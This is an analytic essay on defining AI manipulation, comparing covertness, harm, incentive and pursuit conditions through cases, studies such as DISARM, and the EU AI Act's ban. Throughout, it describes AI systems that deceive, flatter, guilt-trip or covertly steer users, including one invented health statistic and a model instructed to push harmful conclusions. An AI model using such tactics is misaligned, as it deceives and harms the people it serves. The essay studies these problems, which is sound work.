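Klenk adds the case of Zaire, an expert in targeted advertising who has no plans to have children. As she approaches 30, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows why they appear and does her best to ignore them, but she still starts to doubt her decision. In his 2024 paper, Klenk also mentions subscriptions that companies make tiresome to cancel. Customers can often see exactly what the company is doing, and the design still works on them.

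Zaire is a weaker example than Janice of manipulation that isn't covert. Zaire knows how targeting works in general but may not notice when a particular advertisement affects her, so something could still be hidden. Janice can identify the guilt, who is causing it and why. Franklin and colleagues accept covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but name guilt trips as a case where it fails. A companion chatbot trained on return visits could openly pressure its user as Janice's father did, by telling her every evening how lonely it will be until she comes back.

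### Whether open manipulation is really coercion

Carroll and colleagues, who think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation, can reclassify these cases. They say that someone who is aware of an influence is being persuaded if she meaningfully assents to it and coerced if she does not. On this view, Janice's father coerced her, since she never agreed to the guilt.

This doesn't fit the definition of coercion that they report later in the same paper. The philosopher Allen Wood defines it as restricting someone's acceptable choices to a single option. A robber who says "your money or your life" does this, and relies on the victim to reason correctly about what is left. Janice notices and dislikes her father's pressure, but it leaves her options open. Her ticket is still valid, and she can go to New York and feel guilty there. Coercion in Wood's sense can also be hidden. Carroll and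 colleagues suggest that a search engine could exert coercive power over people who depend on it by leaving out results that don't suit its objective, and those people might never find out.

A defender of the covertness condition could classify these cases as something other than manipulation. If Janice's guilt is so strong that going is no longer an acceptable option, her father has coerced her. If she could have resisted and gave in, she has acted on a bad reason, as people sometimes do after hearing an ordinary argument. Either way, she made the decision knowingly. This reply is consistent, but it puts a deliberate guilt trip in the same category as a poor argument, and it implies that the campaign against the recovering alcoholic was not manipulative.

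The covertness requirement also handles the compulsive feed badly. Suppose the fourteen-year-old knows that the app is designed to keep her watching. At one in the morning she wants to stop, but she watches until three, annoyed with herself. She doesn't meaningfully assent to this, but calling it coercion stretches the word, because she could put the phone down. It isn't persuasion either, because the app hasn't given her a reason to keep watching. A definition of manipulation should cover this feed, but one that requires covert influence leaves it out because she knows what the app is doing.

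Klenk concedes that requiring covertness clearly separates manipulation from coercion. Without that requirement, one has to explain how influence can openly interfere with someone's choice and still leave it a choice. He nevertheless drops the requirement and defines manipulation by the influencer's indifference to whether the method reveals reasons to the person.

### Who decides whether it is manipulation

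Klenk's other objection, which doesn't depend on intuitions about examples, is that if manipulation has to be hidden, it stops being manipulation as soon as the victim sees through it. For example, a car salesman might play on a customer's pride by telling him to imagine his colleagues' faces when he arrives in the new model. This would be manipulation only if the customer didn't realise what the salesman was doing, even though the salesman's words and purpose would be the same either way. Klenk finds this wrong in principle, and he worries that it shifts responsibility to the victims, who could apparently prevent manipulation by paying more attention. Governments might then prefer teaching the public to spot tricks over regulating the companies that use them.

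One might defend the covertness condition by distinguishing manipulative behaviour from its effect. A lie that nobody believes is still a lie, though it deceives nobody, and manipulation might similarly need one word for what the salesman does and another for what happens to the customer. Klenk is sympathetic to this distinction but thinks it doesn't save the condition, which is meant to describe the behaviour.

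The incentive test classifies AI systems, but whether a system's influence is covert varies from user to user. The same feed's influence could be covert to a ten-year-old and open to an engineer who builds feeds. A regulator would have to decide what proportion of users must be unaware of the influence before the system counts as manipulative, and a company could lower that proportion without changing any recommendations.

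One could instead require only an attempt to hide the influence. The salesman would then be manipulative even if the customer saw through him. Klenk notes that Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum reject this option. It is also hard to apply to a recommender, which typically shows videos without explanation but doesn't conceal anything. To decide whether it was trying to hide something, one would need the tests for intent, which have their own difficulties.

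### What a notice changes

A company can make its influence less covert by telling people what it trains its system to do. Suppose the feed opens each night with the notice "We train this app to keep you here." The teenager now knows what the reward is, but the same videos weaken her resolve as much as before, unless the notice itself helps her stop. If manipulation must be covert, and her ignorance of the reward was the only covertness that counted, the feed is no longer manipulative, but a tutor whose developers never thought to publish such a notice still is. Klenk makes the related point that disclaimers may counter hidden influence but leave other forms of manipulation untouched.

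Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested whether disclosure weakens a language model's influence in conversation. They instructed the model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, to steer people towards a harmful conclusion without revealing that it had an aim. For instance, it might nudge someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions. The 488 participants, recruited online in the United States, first rated how true they thought eight statements were, from 0 to 100. Each then chose a topic from among those on which their belief and confidence were lowest, and sent the model seven to ten messages.

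Of the participants, 250 had an ordinary chat and the other 238 used an interface called DISARM. After the model's third reply, DISARM interrupted them with a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative, and from then on it tagged replies that used emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Participants could open a tagged reply to see the relevant phrase highlighted, the name of the tactic, an explanation of how it might be affecting them and the hidden aim it might serve.

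In the ordinary chat, people moved an average of 15.3 points towards the model's conclusion. With DISARM they moved 3.3 points, 78% less, and rated the advice as more biased (5.55 against 4.30 on a seven-point scale). Participants' confidence in their beliefs rose by about 11 points in both groups, so the disclosures changed what people believed much more than how sure they were.

This is good evidence that people resist influence better when they can see it, but it doesn't show that the influence disappears. Some of the remaining 3.3 points may come from the three replies that people read before the notice. Because there was no comparison with a neutral model, some may also be movement that any conversation on the topic would have produced. But people who were aware of the influence often didn't resist it. About 40% of the messages from people using DISARM showed no pushback, and under 5%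 challenged the model's motives. People who went along with the model more often also tended to move further towards its conclusion, though this is only a correlation.

The result also illustrates Klenk's objection. Both groups talked to the same model with the same instructions. If manipulation must be hidden, the model manipulated the people in the ordinary chat but largely stopped manipulating the others after the third reply, though its instructions hadn't changed. Smith and colleagues don't draw that conclusion. They argue that users shouldn't be solely responsible for resisting and that a safer system would drop its hidden aim when someone objects.

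DISARM disclosed far more than a one-line notice would, because the model had to plan its tactic before each reply and the interface displayed the plan. No such plan is available for a chatbot that has only learned to flatter from its ratings. Smith and colleagues tried to identify tactics from the text alone and gave up. Two of them labelled 100 replies and agreed only moderately, with scores between 0.35 and 0.49 on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model's labels barely agreed with theirs, scoring from 0.01 to 0.11. An auditor who had to establish that a system was hiding its means would have the same trouble, since even people looking for a tactic can disagree about whether it is there.

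The experiment covered beliefs in a single conversation, so it provides little evidence about habits that form over months. Smith and colleagues also tested the interface only on a manipulative model, so it is unclear whether the disclosures helped people tell manipulation from good advice or made them discount anything that carried a warning. This matters for the tutor, because its developers could truthfully display "We train this app to win your approval." A student who doubted a correct explanation of fractions because of this message would learn less maths, despite knowing more about the tutor.

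## Requiring that the influence be harmful

A test for covertness does not depend on whether a student ends up learning less maths. Most complaints about the predatory feed are also about harm, such as a fourteen-year-old watching until three in the morning and going to school on four hours' sleep. A natural condition is therefore that the influence must leave the person worse off, and this looks like the most promising condition so far. It distinguishes the good tutor, which raises its students' exam marks, from the app that lowers them by making students dependent, although the two have the same diagram and the same probabilities. It also covers a feed whose user knows exactly what it is doing to her.

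### Harm as a comparison

In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) start from what they describe as the most widely accepted philosophical definition. An action harms someone overall if and only if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. To turn this into a measure, they need a causal model, a utility function that scores how good each outcome is for the person, and a default action ā to compare with. If the system does a and the outcome is y, the harm is

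E[max{0, U(ā, Y_ā) − U(a, y)}]

Here Y_ā is the outcome the default would have produced, and the expectation averages over what that outcome might have been, given what actually happened. Because of the "max", only shortfalls count.

Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have an 80% survival rate, but treatment 1 doesn't kill anyone who would have survived untreated, so its expected harm is zero. Half of the patients treatment 2 kills would have survived untreated, so its expected harm is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

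Measuring expected harm is useful when a system treats some users differently from others. The therapy chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained gave appropriate advice to 98% of users and encouraged the harmful plans of the other 2%. If each user in the large group gains one unit of welfare and each user in the small group loses ten, the average user is 0.78 units better off. The expected harm is still 0.2 units per user, because one person's gain doesn't cancel another's loss.

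The drawback is that nobody can observe what would have happened to the same person otherwise. A trial of either treatment would find 80% survival against 50% without treatment, which is compatible with an expected harm anywhere from 0 to 0.2. A platform that switches its feed off for half its users likewise learns the average effect but not how many people the feed made worse off. It needs a causal model of its users to narrow the range of possible harm.

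The definition also leaves open what the default action is. Richens and colleagues consider this an advantage. They liken asking whether an action was harmful to asking whether a treatment was effective, which can't be answered without saying what the treatment is being compared with. If Alice doesn't give Bob a set of golf clubs, she has merely failed to benefit him, because the default is that she gives him nothing. But if she works in a golf shop and Bob has already paid, the default is that she hands them over, so withholding them harms him. In both cases the default is whatever Alice was obliged to do. Similarly, if an app doesn't suggest to a teenager at eleven o'clock that she stop using it, whether it harms her depends on whether it should have made the suggestion. Deciding that requires a judgement about what companies owe their users, but not yet one about manipulation.

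*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) offers a rival definition that uses a default level of utility instead of a default action. Roughly, an action harms someone if it causes an outcome below that level when another action would have led to a better one. Someone still has to choose the level, for example by deciding how much sleep a fourteen-year-old should get. Richens and colleagues give the example of a thief who takes half of someone's lottery winnings. The victim is still rich, so any fixed default level would probably miss the harm, and the level would have to be higher for lottery winners than for other people.

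### The person's initial state

The simplest baseline for judging whether an AI system has harmed someone is how the person was before using it. Carroll and colleagues cite a paper on recommender systems that equates manipulation with any significant change in preferences. That treats every such change as harm, even when a student comes to enjoy maths.

Comparing how well off a person is before and after the influence is a more sensible test of harm, but it also fails, because people change anyway. Suppose a bereaved man would have largely recovered within six months. A companion chatbot trained on return visits keeps him at home in the evenings, and after six months he has recovered only a little. He is better off than when he installed it, so by this test the chatbot has not harmed him.

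### Natural shifts

The obvious fix is to compare the user with how he would have developed without the chatbot. Micah Carroll and colleagues call the changes that would have happened anyway "natural shifts". In earlier work, Carroll and three other researchers tried to estimate how people's preferences would shift without a recommender. The natural distribution in path-specific objectives serves as a similar baseline.

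This baseline handles the bereaved man correctly, but a person's natural course may be a bad one. Suppose a man's friends are drawing him into a violent movement, and his news feed changes his mind by showing him interviews with people who left it. The feed has harmed him if any departure from his natural course counts as harm. Counting only losses of welfare implies that the feed helped him, but then the baseline is too low. If he had been heading for prison, a feed that instead led him to lose his job and his marriage would also have left him better off. Carroll and colleagues raise the related worry that users' politics might have become more polarised, or moved to the left or right, without the system.

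"Without the system" is also ambiguous. Carroll and colleagues note that it could mean random recommendations, posts in order of date, a competitor's recommender, or no platform at all. Even "no platform" could mean that one person loses it or that everyone does. A teenager who loses the app while her friends keep it may be left out of their conversations and be worse off, but if they all lose it, they may all sleep better.

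### A rival or random system

Comparing a feed with a competitor's recommender can make a harmful feed count as harmless or even beneficial, though this might seem the most realistic comparison because someone who closes one app often opens another. Suppose a feed keeps the teenager up until three, but she would otherwise have used a rival feed until four. By this comparison, the first feed has gained her an hour's sleep. If the two feeds are equally bad, neither counts as harming her, since each only replaces the other.

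Philosophers call this the pre-emption problem. In the version Richens and colleagues discuss, Alice robs Bob a moment before Eve would have taken the same things. Bob would have lost them anyway, yet Alice has clearly harmed him. They solve this by measuring only the direct effect of Alice's action, holding fixed that Eve did not rob him. For the feed, this means comparing the teenager's night with one in which both the feed and the rival app stayed closed.

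However, another pair of cases from Richens and colleagues shows that the direct effect isn't always the right one to measure. In one, Alice steals a dollar from Bob, which happens to stop Eve from stealing two. In the other, Alice kills Bob painlessly because she has no other way to save him from being tortured to death. Most people would say that Alice harmed Bob in the first case, and Richens and colleagues think that intuitively she didn't in the second. Because the two causal models are the same apart from the variable names, no single measure fits both cases. Richens and colleagues acknowledge this, and use the direct effect for the theft and the total effect for the killing. Choosing between the measures requires knowing which effects are morally relevant, and the model doesn't contain that information.

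Comparing a system with a random one avoids the problem of rivals' harms being used to excuse each other, but it can set a very low standard. Random videos might include some that frighten the teenager badly, so a feed that filters those out could be less harmful overall even if it keeps her watching until three. Likewise, a maths app that makes its students dependent might still leave them better off than exercises in random order. It would then count as harmless, although any competent tutor would have taught them far more.

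### Two Bobs who disagree

Even with an agreed baseline, the measure needs a utility function, and a system that changes people's preferences can change their utility function too. Carroll, Foote and colleagues illustrate this with Bob, whose AI system can either leave him alone or show him conspiracy theories. He becomes a conspiracy theorist if it shows them to him, and goes back to normal if it then stops.

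| | Leaving Bob alone | Showing him conspiracy theories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value per step by his original preferences | 10 | −100 |
| Value per step by his new preferences | −100 | 100 |

A system trained on Bob's reactions in the moment receives a reward of −100 the first time it shows him a conspiracy theory and 100 each time after that. Over two steps this adds up to 0, less than the 20 it would get by leaving him alone. Over three steps it adds up to 100, compared with 30 for leaving him alone. The system therefore gets more reward by influencing Bob if the interaction lasts at least three steps.

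By Bob's original preferences, being left alone for ten steps is worth 100 and being influenced throughout is worth −1,000. If inaction is the default, the influence has harmed him by 1,100. By his new preferences, being left alone is worth −1,000 and being influenced is worth 1,000, so he has benefited by 2,000. Both calculations use the same events, baseline and definition of harm.

One might object that the original Bob's −100 is too small. If he dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, he should assign a larger penalty, one that grows with the number of steps and always outweighs the later gains. Carroll, Foote and colleagues reply that the later Bob could then raise his own numbers to make the influence worthwhile again, and the two could keep adjusting their numbers in response to each other indefinitely. They add that the sum makes sense only if a person's reactions at different times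 can be compared on a single scale, and philosophers dispute whether they can.

A case with exactly the same numbers as Bob's table makes it less obvious that the original Bob is right. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and her AI personal trainer can leave her there or nudge her to work out. When she is tired, she doesn't want nudges. Once a workout has energised her, she wants them, including for times when she will be tired. Many people would side with the later Diana, although the nudges could also seem paternalistic.

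As with the tutor and the app that makes students dependent, a rule that refers only to the mathematics must treat the two cases alike, so it can't favor the original Bob in one and the later Diana in the other. Carroll, Foote and colleagues accept that a fuller description might separate the cases. One could add, for instance, that conspiracy theories are mostly false or that exercise is good for people. But they doubt that developers could include everything relevant for a system that deals with people's hobbies, travel and politics. And the additions, rather than the rule, would then determine which changes are good.

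### Eight ways to choose whose preferences count

Carroll, Foote and colleagues compare eight possible objectives for a system whose users' preferences change. Each objective can also be used to judge whether an influence left someone worse off.

Five of them use preferences that the person has at some point, or could have. Real-time reward scores each step by the person's preferences at that step, which is roughly how engagement training works. Final reward scores every step by the preferences the person ends up with, and initial reward uses the ones they started with. Myopic reward uses current preferences but optimizes only one step ahead. Privileged reward uses a single set of preferences that the designers consider correct.

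Two others depend on how the person's preferences would have developed without the system. Natural-shifts reward scores each step by the preferences the person would have had by then. Constrained real-time reward scores each step by the person's actual preferences at the time, but the system may act only in ways that leave those preferences to develop as they would have without it. The eighth, ParetoUD, takes into account every set of preferences the person could come to have.

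A third story in the paper, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, shows how the objectives differ. In it, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he isn't pursuing it. His AI assistant could motivate him, but if it did, he would hate life as a poet. The table shows what a system would do under each objective if Bob starts with his original preferences, Diana starts tired, and there are enough steps for influence to be worthwhile.

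| Objective | Bob | Diana | Derek |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real-time | Influence | Nudge | Leave alone |
| Final | Influence | Nudge | Encourage until the last step |
| Initial | Leave alone | Leave alone | Encourage |
| Myopic | Leave alone | Leave alone | Encourage |
| Privileged, with original preferences | Leave alone | Leave alone | Encourage |
| Privileged, with later preferences | Influence | Nudge | Leave alone |
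| Natural shifts | Leave alone | Leave alone | Encourage |
| Constrained real-time | Leave alone | Leave alone | Leave alone |
| ParetoUD | Leave alone | Leave alone | Leave alone |

The columns for Bob and Diana necessarily match. Final reward is the most permissive objective, because it accepts almost anything a system does if the person ends up approving of it. A system with this objective would influence Bob even if it had only one step, because Bob would value that step at 100 after being influenced, but only at 10 if left alone. The paper suggests that the standard training of language models on human comparisons resembles this objective, because raters judge an answer after reading it.

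Initial reward can trap people, even though it looks safer. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when he starts using the system, the system keeps showing him conspiracy theories and revives his interest if he loses it. A therapy chatbot trained on what a patient approved of at the start would similarly encourage his unhealthy habits of thought, even if he would have come to question them. Initial reward also doesn't reliably keep people as they are. Derek's assistant serves his original ambition by turning him into someone who no longer has it and who rates each step of his new life at −10.

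The paper concludes that each of the eight objectives either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious. This conclusion rests on small examples built to reveal failures, so it doesn't show how often the objectives would fail in practice. The list is not exhaustive, and the authors note that labels such as "undesirable" are their own judgements. Some readers will think that Derek's assistant should help him try to be a poet. That disagreement is a problem for a definition that relies on harm, because people can agree on all the facts about Derek and still disagree about whether the assistant harmed him.

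### Influence that nobody would object to

ParetoUD is meant to avoid choosing between a person's earlier and later selves. It relies on a condition called unambiguous desirability. Write EU_θ(π) for the expected total value of a policy π by the preferences θ. The policy is unambiguously desirable if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction)

for every θ that the person could come to have. Among the policies that pass, ParetoUD then picks one that can't be improved by one set of preferences without becoming worse by another.

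The condition has an obvious appeal as a test for harm because, if a system passes, no version of the person would rather it had done nothing. The condition also sometimes allows influence. In another of the paper's examples, Taylor can't decide between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The version of Taylor who wants to cook and the version who wants to teach disagree about which career is best, but they and the undecided Taylor all think staying undecided is worst. The condition therefore allows an assistant to persuade Taylor to take up either career.

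Bob's original preferences rule out showing him any conspiracy theories, which seems right. But the preferences Diana has when tired rule out any nudge in the same way. In both cases only inaction passes the condition, and it always passes because it is no worse than itself. Carroll, Foote and colleagues regard this caution as the condition's main weakness. They suggest that if only inaction passes, designers should perhaps ask whether to build the system at all.

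The condition is even stricter for a tutor, because it covers every state that some policy could bring about, including policies the tutor would never follow. A tutor could mock a pupil until she hated maths so much that she would rate every lesson as worse than no lesson. Those preferences count even if the tutor is always kind, because mockery could produce them, and they rule out teaching her. One could exclude preferences that only mistreatment would produce, but that requires first deciding which influence is mistreatment.

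### Manipulation that benefits its target

Another objection, separate from the difficulties of establishing harm, is that some manipulation may do its target good. A definition that requires harm would wrongly exclude such cases.

Carroll and colleagues give the example of default enrolment on organ donor registers. Many more people are registered if the form enrols them unless they opt out, because changing a default takes effort and people tend to leave it alone. If this is manipulation, it may be a beneficial kind. But whether it is manipulation is debatable, since the form hides nothing and opting out may take only a tick. The main beneficiaries are also the patients who receive the organs, not the people whom the form influences. Default enrolment in a pension scheme would be a better example of a benefit to the people influenced, but it is just as doubtful whether that is manipulation.

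Suppose a health chatbot trained on approval frightens a smoker into quitting with an invented statistic about men his age. He lives ten years longer as a result and rates the chatbot highly. He is better off on almost any baseline, and his preferences both before and after the lie favor quitting. Yet the chatbot got its high rating by deceiving him. A definition of manipulation that requires harm would exclude this case, and also that of a company that routinely lied to its users for their own good.

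### Lost autonomy as the harm

Someone who wants to keep the harm condition can say that the lie did harm the smoker, because it took the decision away from him. Carroll and colleagues note that even beneficial manipulation might count as harmful because it overrides a person's autonomy or rational deliberation.

This condition risks being circular. The tutor also changes what its students decide, but nobody thinks it takes away their autonomy. If the difference is that the chatbot manipulated the smoker while the tutor taught its students, then identifying the harm requires identifying manipulation first. Every case of manipulation would then meet the condition, but the condition would not help to identify any of them.

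Avoiding the circle requires an account of autonomy that doesn't mention manipulation. One option is to measure a lasting capacity, such as whether students can solve problems without the app. This would count the app that makes them dependent as harmful and the tutor as beneficial, without first judging whether either is manipulative. But the smoker can still make decisions as well as before, so the measure doesn't cover the case that prompted the reply.

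The other option is to say that the lie harmed the smoker by bypassing his reasoning, regardless of its effect on his capacities. This covers his case, but the condition then depends on how the influence worked and no longer on whether he ended up worse off.

### Harms that are clear without a theory

Defenders of the condition can reply that it doesn't have to settle every case. Carroll, Foote and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic for a similar reason. People usually help each other in acceptable ways even though they have no general theory of how to help someone whose preferences are changing, and an AI system might learn to do the same.

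Some influence counts as harmful under almost any baseline or standard of welfare. The teenager who watches until three is worse off than she was before she had the app, than she would be with no app, and probably than she would be with random videos. She wanted to stop at one, and she regrets it in the morning. The feed seems harmless only when compared with an equally bad rival. The encouragement of theft and drug use in the experiment by Williams and colleagues is about as clearly harmful. Judging these cases requires some view of what is good for people, but it doesn't require first deciding whether the influence was manipulation, so the harm condition does narrow the definition here.

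A harm requirement might filter quite well. In the regulator's example, 700 systems act on their incentives and 50 of those are manipulative. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 60 of the 700 do clear harm, including 40 of the 50 manipulative ones. The chance that a flagged system is manipulative then rises from about 7% to 67%. But the errors matter as much as the gain. The 20 wrongly flagged systems might include a tutor that honestly teaches a popular but mistaken method. The ten missed systems might include chatbots that deceive people for their own good, and feeds that shift political opinions. Carroll and colleagues expect that, in realistic settings, any attempt to say which changes in belief are harmful will be politically fraught. People agree that children need sleep, but that doesn't help a regulator decide whether a news feed has harmed a reader by making him more religious.

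### Asking people what change they want

When outsiders disagree about what is good for someone, they can ask her. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking users in advance what change they want, and asking afterwards whether they approve of the change that occurred. For example, a platform can ask people in advance how much time they would like to spend on it.

This could distinguish Diana from Bob without a theory of welfare. Diana might have signed up for the trainer while rested and asked it to ignore her complaints when she was tired, whereas Bob never asked to become a conspiracy theorist. Their tables are the same because they contain ratings only of the system's actions, not of the change from one set of preferences to another. Carroll, Foote and colleagues list this as a limitation of their model, and suggest that letting people rate such changes directly might better capture which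 influence is legitimate.

Asking both whether someone wanted a change beforehand and whether they approve of it afterwards is more informative than asking only one of these questions. If they wanted it and approve of it afterwards, as a student learning fractions usually does, there is little reason to call it harmful. If they neither wanted it nor approve of it, as with the teenager's late nights, it is nearly as easy to judge the change harmful. Bob's case remains hard because he didn't want the change but approves of it later. Derek's case is also hard if he asked his assistant for encouragement.

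Requests can also conflict. Carroll, Foote and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order her a takeaway. Obeying the earlier request overrides what she wants now, but obeying the later one makes the earlier request useless. People also can't ask for changes they don't foresee. A reader who opens a news app has not requested any particular belief about tomorrow's events, so advance approval would have to cover kinds of change, and someone would have to decide how broad those kinds may be.

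Asking people afterwards has a further problem in systems trained on approval. If developers use the answers as a reward, a chatbot could score well either by helping someone change in the way she asked or by changing what she thinks of the result. To keep the answers useful as a check for harm, developers would have to leave them out of the training data and avoid choosing between versions of the chatbot based on which gets the most approval.

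## Combining the conditions

None of the four conditions identifies manipulative systems on its own. But they fail in different cases, so a definition that required several at once might do better. In a March 2023 preprint, Carroll and colleagues called a system manipulative if it behaves "as if it were pursuing an incentive" to alter a person or another agent, and if the influence is intentional and covert. The version they published that autumn drops this definition and discusses how researchers might make each of the four conditions precise and why each is hard to include. The preprint's online listing still shows the old abstract, so someone who reads only that will find a definition that the published paper doesn't contain.

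### The dropped definition

The old definition uses three of the conditions and leaves out harm, which the preprint treats as neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation. The definition can therefore include the health chatbot that used an invented statistic to frighten a smoker into quitting, even though he was better off afterwards.

The words "as if" let a tester judge a system by its behaviour without claiming anything about what goes on inside it. Read literally, they also remove the requirement that training rewarded the system for changing people. Strictly speaking, a chatbot trained against a frozen reward model has no incentive to sway its users, but if it consistently flatters them, it acts as if it had one. The old definition can therefore include a case that the incentive test misses.

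The drawback, which Carroll and colleagues acknowledged in the preprint, is that any behaviour fits some objective. For example, a chatbot that gets train times wrong acts as if it were rewarded for making people miss their trains. That explanation is implausible, presumably because the objective predicts nothing else the chatbot does. One could count an objective only if it predicts the system's behaviour in new situations, but checking this brings back the problems with testing for intent. The old definition also relies on intent and on the person being unaware, so the published paper's doubts about measuring intent and about how unaware a person has to be apply to it too.

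### What adding a condition can do

Let M be the set of manipulative systems, and let I, P, C and H be the sets of systems that meet the conditions of incentive, pursuit, covertness and harm. A definition that requires all four covers only the systems in all four sets, I ∩ P ∩ C ∩ H. The manipulative systems it misses are

(M ∖ I) ∪ (M ∖ P) ∪ (M ∖ C) ∪ (M ∖ H)

A definition that requires all four conditions misses every manipulative system that any one of them misses. Adding a condition can only shrink the class of systems that count as manipulative, so it can't bring back a case that another condition wrongly excluded. For example, the smoker's chatbot fails the harm condition, the flattering chatbot with the frozen reward model fails the incentive condition, and a companion chatbot that openly makes its user feel guilty for leaving may fail the covertness condition.

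Combining conditions works better against overgeneration, because a harmless system has to meet every condition before the definition wrongly includes it. How much this helps depends on whether the conditions exclude different systems. The regulator's 1,000 systems give an idea, using the same invented figures as before and the broad sense of covertness, in which any ignorance about the system counts:

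| Condition added | Systems still flagged | Manipulative systems among them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incentive | 1,000 | 50 |
| Pursuit | 700 | 50 |
| Covertness | 700 | 50 |
| Harm | 60 | 40 |

The harm condition does the most to separate manipulative systems from the rest, while the incentive and covertness conditions remove nothing. The pursuit condition removes many systems partly because the regulator applied it before harm. Suppose 10 of the 300 systems that haven't learned to act on their incentives still do clear harm by accident. A regulator who started with harm would be left with 70 systems, 40 of them manipulative. Requiring pursuit would then remove only those 10 and raise the manipulative share from 57% to 67%.

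A narrower covertness condition, requiring that people be unaware the system is changing them, would do more. Suppose it removes 10 of the 20 wrongly flagged systems, but also 5 of the 40 manipulative ones, because those five pressure people openly. The manipulative share of flagged systems then rises to 78%, but the regulator misses 15 of the 50 manipulative systems instead of 10.

To recover missed cases, a definition has to join conditions with "or" instead of "and". Kenton and colleagues did this by accepting bypassed deliberation, a faulty mental state or pressure as the way an influence works. One could similarly require an influence to be either covert or openly coercive in tone. This would cover the companion chatbot again, but it might also cover a blunt anti-smoking campaign unless one first specified which kinds of pressure are acceptable.

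### Eight cases

Individual cases show where the conditions go wrong more clearly than totals do. In the table below, the first system orders maths exercises and earns reward from test results. The therapy chatbot earns reward when patients report fewer symptoms, and its patient has recovered but stopped speaking to his parents. The clickbait feed learns from the next click. The flattering chatbot, trained against a frozen reward model, has praised a poor business plan, and its user has lost her savings. The companion app learns from return visits, and one user has given up an evening with friends because the app made him feel guilty for leaving. The health campaign is a chatbot that states its purpose and earns reward when people book an appointment to stop smoking. The habit coach earns reward when its user keeps the resolutions she gave it. In the last case, a chatbot has accidentally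 given someone the wrong deadline for claiming a benefit.

An asterisk marks an answer that requires a prior judgement about which influence is legitimate, or about what people are entitled to know.

| Case | Incentive | Pursuit | Covert | Harmful | Meets all four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exercise tutor | Yes | Yes | Depends* | No | No |
| Therapy chatbot | Yes | Yes | Depends* | Depends* | Depends* |
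| Clickbait feed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Slightly | Only if slight harm counts |
| Flattering chatbot | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Companion app | Yes | Yes | Depends* | Yes | Depends* |
| Health campaign | Yes | Yes | Depends* | No | No |
| Habit coach | Yes | Yes | Depends* | No | No |
| Accidental wrong answer | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The combined definition classifies four cases correctly but gets the flattering chatbot wrong. It excludes the tutor, the campaign and the coach because they do no harm, whether or not they count as covert. It excludes the accidental answer because the chatbot gains nothing from it, so the incentive and pursuit conditions are useful for separating manipulation from error.

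The entries for covertness depend on a judgement because each of those five users knows some things and not others. The coach's user knows that it is trying to change her habits, since she asked it to, but not that it sends reminders at nine in the evening because she gives in most easily then. The campaign is open about its aim, but it doesn't mention that it picked a story about a dying father because the reader had said she has children. If this kind of ignorance is enough to make influence covert, all eight cases are covert and the condition excludes nothing. If it isn't enough, the condition excludes the companion app, because its user can see that it is making him feel guilty.

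The therapy chatbot case also requires a judgement about harm. Whether the patient is worse off without his parents depends on what they were like, and on whether we should judge by his old view of them or his new one.

The dropped definition does surprisingly well here. Suppose that influence is covert only if people don't realise the system is changing them, and that the flattering chatbot counts as acting "as if" it had an incentive. The definition then covers the clickbait feed and the flattering chatbot, excludes five of the others and misses only the companion app. This is better than the result of requiring all four conditions, but it depends on the assumptions in the table about what users notice. The definition would count the tutor as manipulating a student who hasn't noticed that it cured her fear of fractions, but not a classmate who has noticed its effect on her. In the broader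 sense of covertness, the definition would correctly add the companion app, but it would also add the tutor, the therapy chatbot, the campaign and the coach.

Another option is to require any three of the four conditions. With the narrow sense of covertness and the "as if" reading, this rule covers the feed, the flattering chatbot, the companion app and the smoker's chatbot, and leaves only the therapy chatbot undecided. But it still counts the tutor as manipulative for the student who didn't notice the change. It also accepts the combination of incentive, covertness and harm, which Carroll and colleagues found too lax, so the lonely man's random video counts as manipulative again.

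### The European Union's ban

A combined definition has had legal force in the European Union since 2 February 2025. Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, bans companies from selling an AI system, or putting one to use, if the following conditions all hold:

1. The system deploys "subliminal techniques beyond a person’s consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
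2. The techniques have "the objective, or the effect of materially distorting the behaviour" of a person or group. They do so by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision", and people take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
3. This causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) add that there must be a plausible causal link from the techniques to the distorted behaviour, and from that behaviour to the harm. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the regulation.

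The article doesn't mention rewards or training, so it can apply to a system that has no incentive to change anyone. It also joins some of its conditions with "or" and others with "and". The Commission's first proposal covered only subliminal techniques, and manipulative and deceptive ones were added later, after amendments from the European Parliament, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. Adding a requirement would not have helped legislators who thought the ban too narrow, because it would have narrowed the ban further.

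### Objective or effect

The objective in the second condition may belong to the company that built the system, the company using it, or the system itself. It differs from the system's advertised purpose, since few companies would advertise an intention to distort people's behaviour.

Because the ban covers a system's "effect", nobody has to prove an objective. The guidelines describe a well-being chatbot, built to encourage healthy living, that exploits some users' vulnerabilities and drives them to exercise without rest or water, which could reasonably be expected to cause a heart attack or another serious health problem. The ban applies if the provider failed to take suitable precautions, even if it intended none of this.

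The European Commission takes "purposefully" manipulative techniques to include those designed to influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy, and those that "objectively aim" to do so. A technique can therefore qualify even if no person intended it to manipulate. A system may pick up such techniques from its training data, for which the guidelines cite Carroll and colleagues, or because it can game human feedback. But if the manipulative behaviour is "merely incidental" and the provider has taken precautions, the system falls outside the ban.

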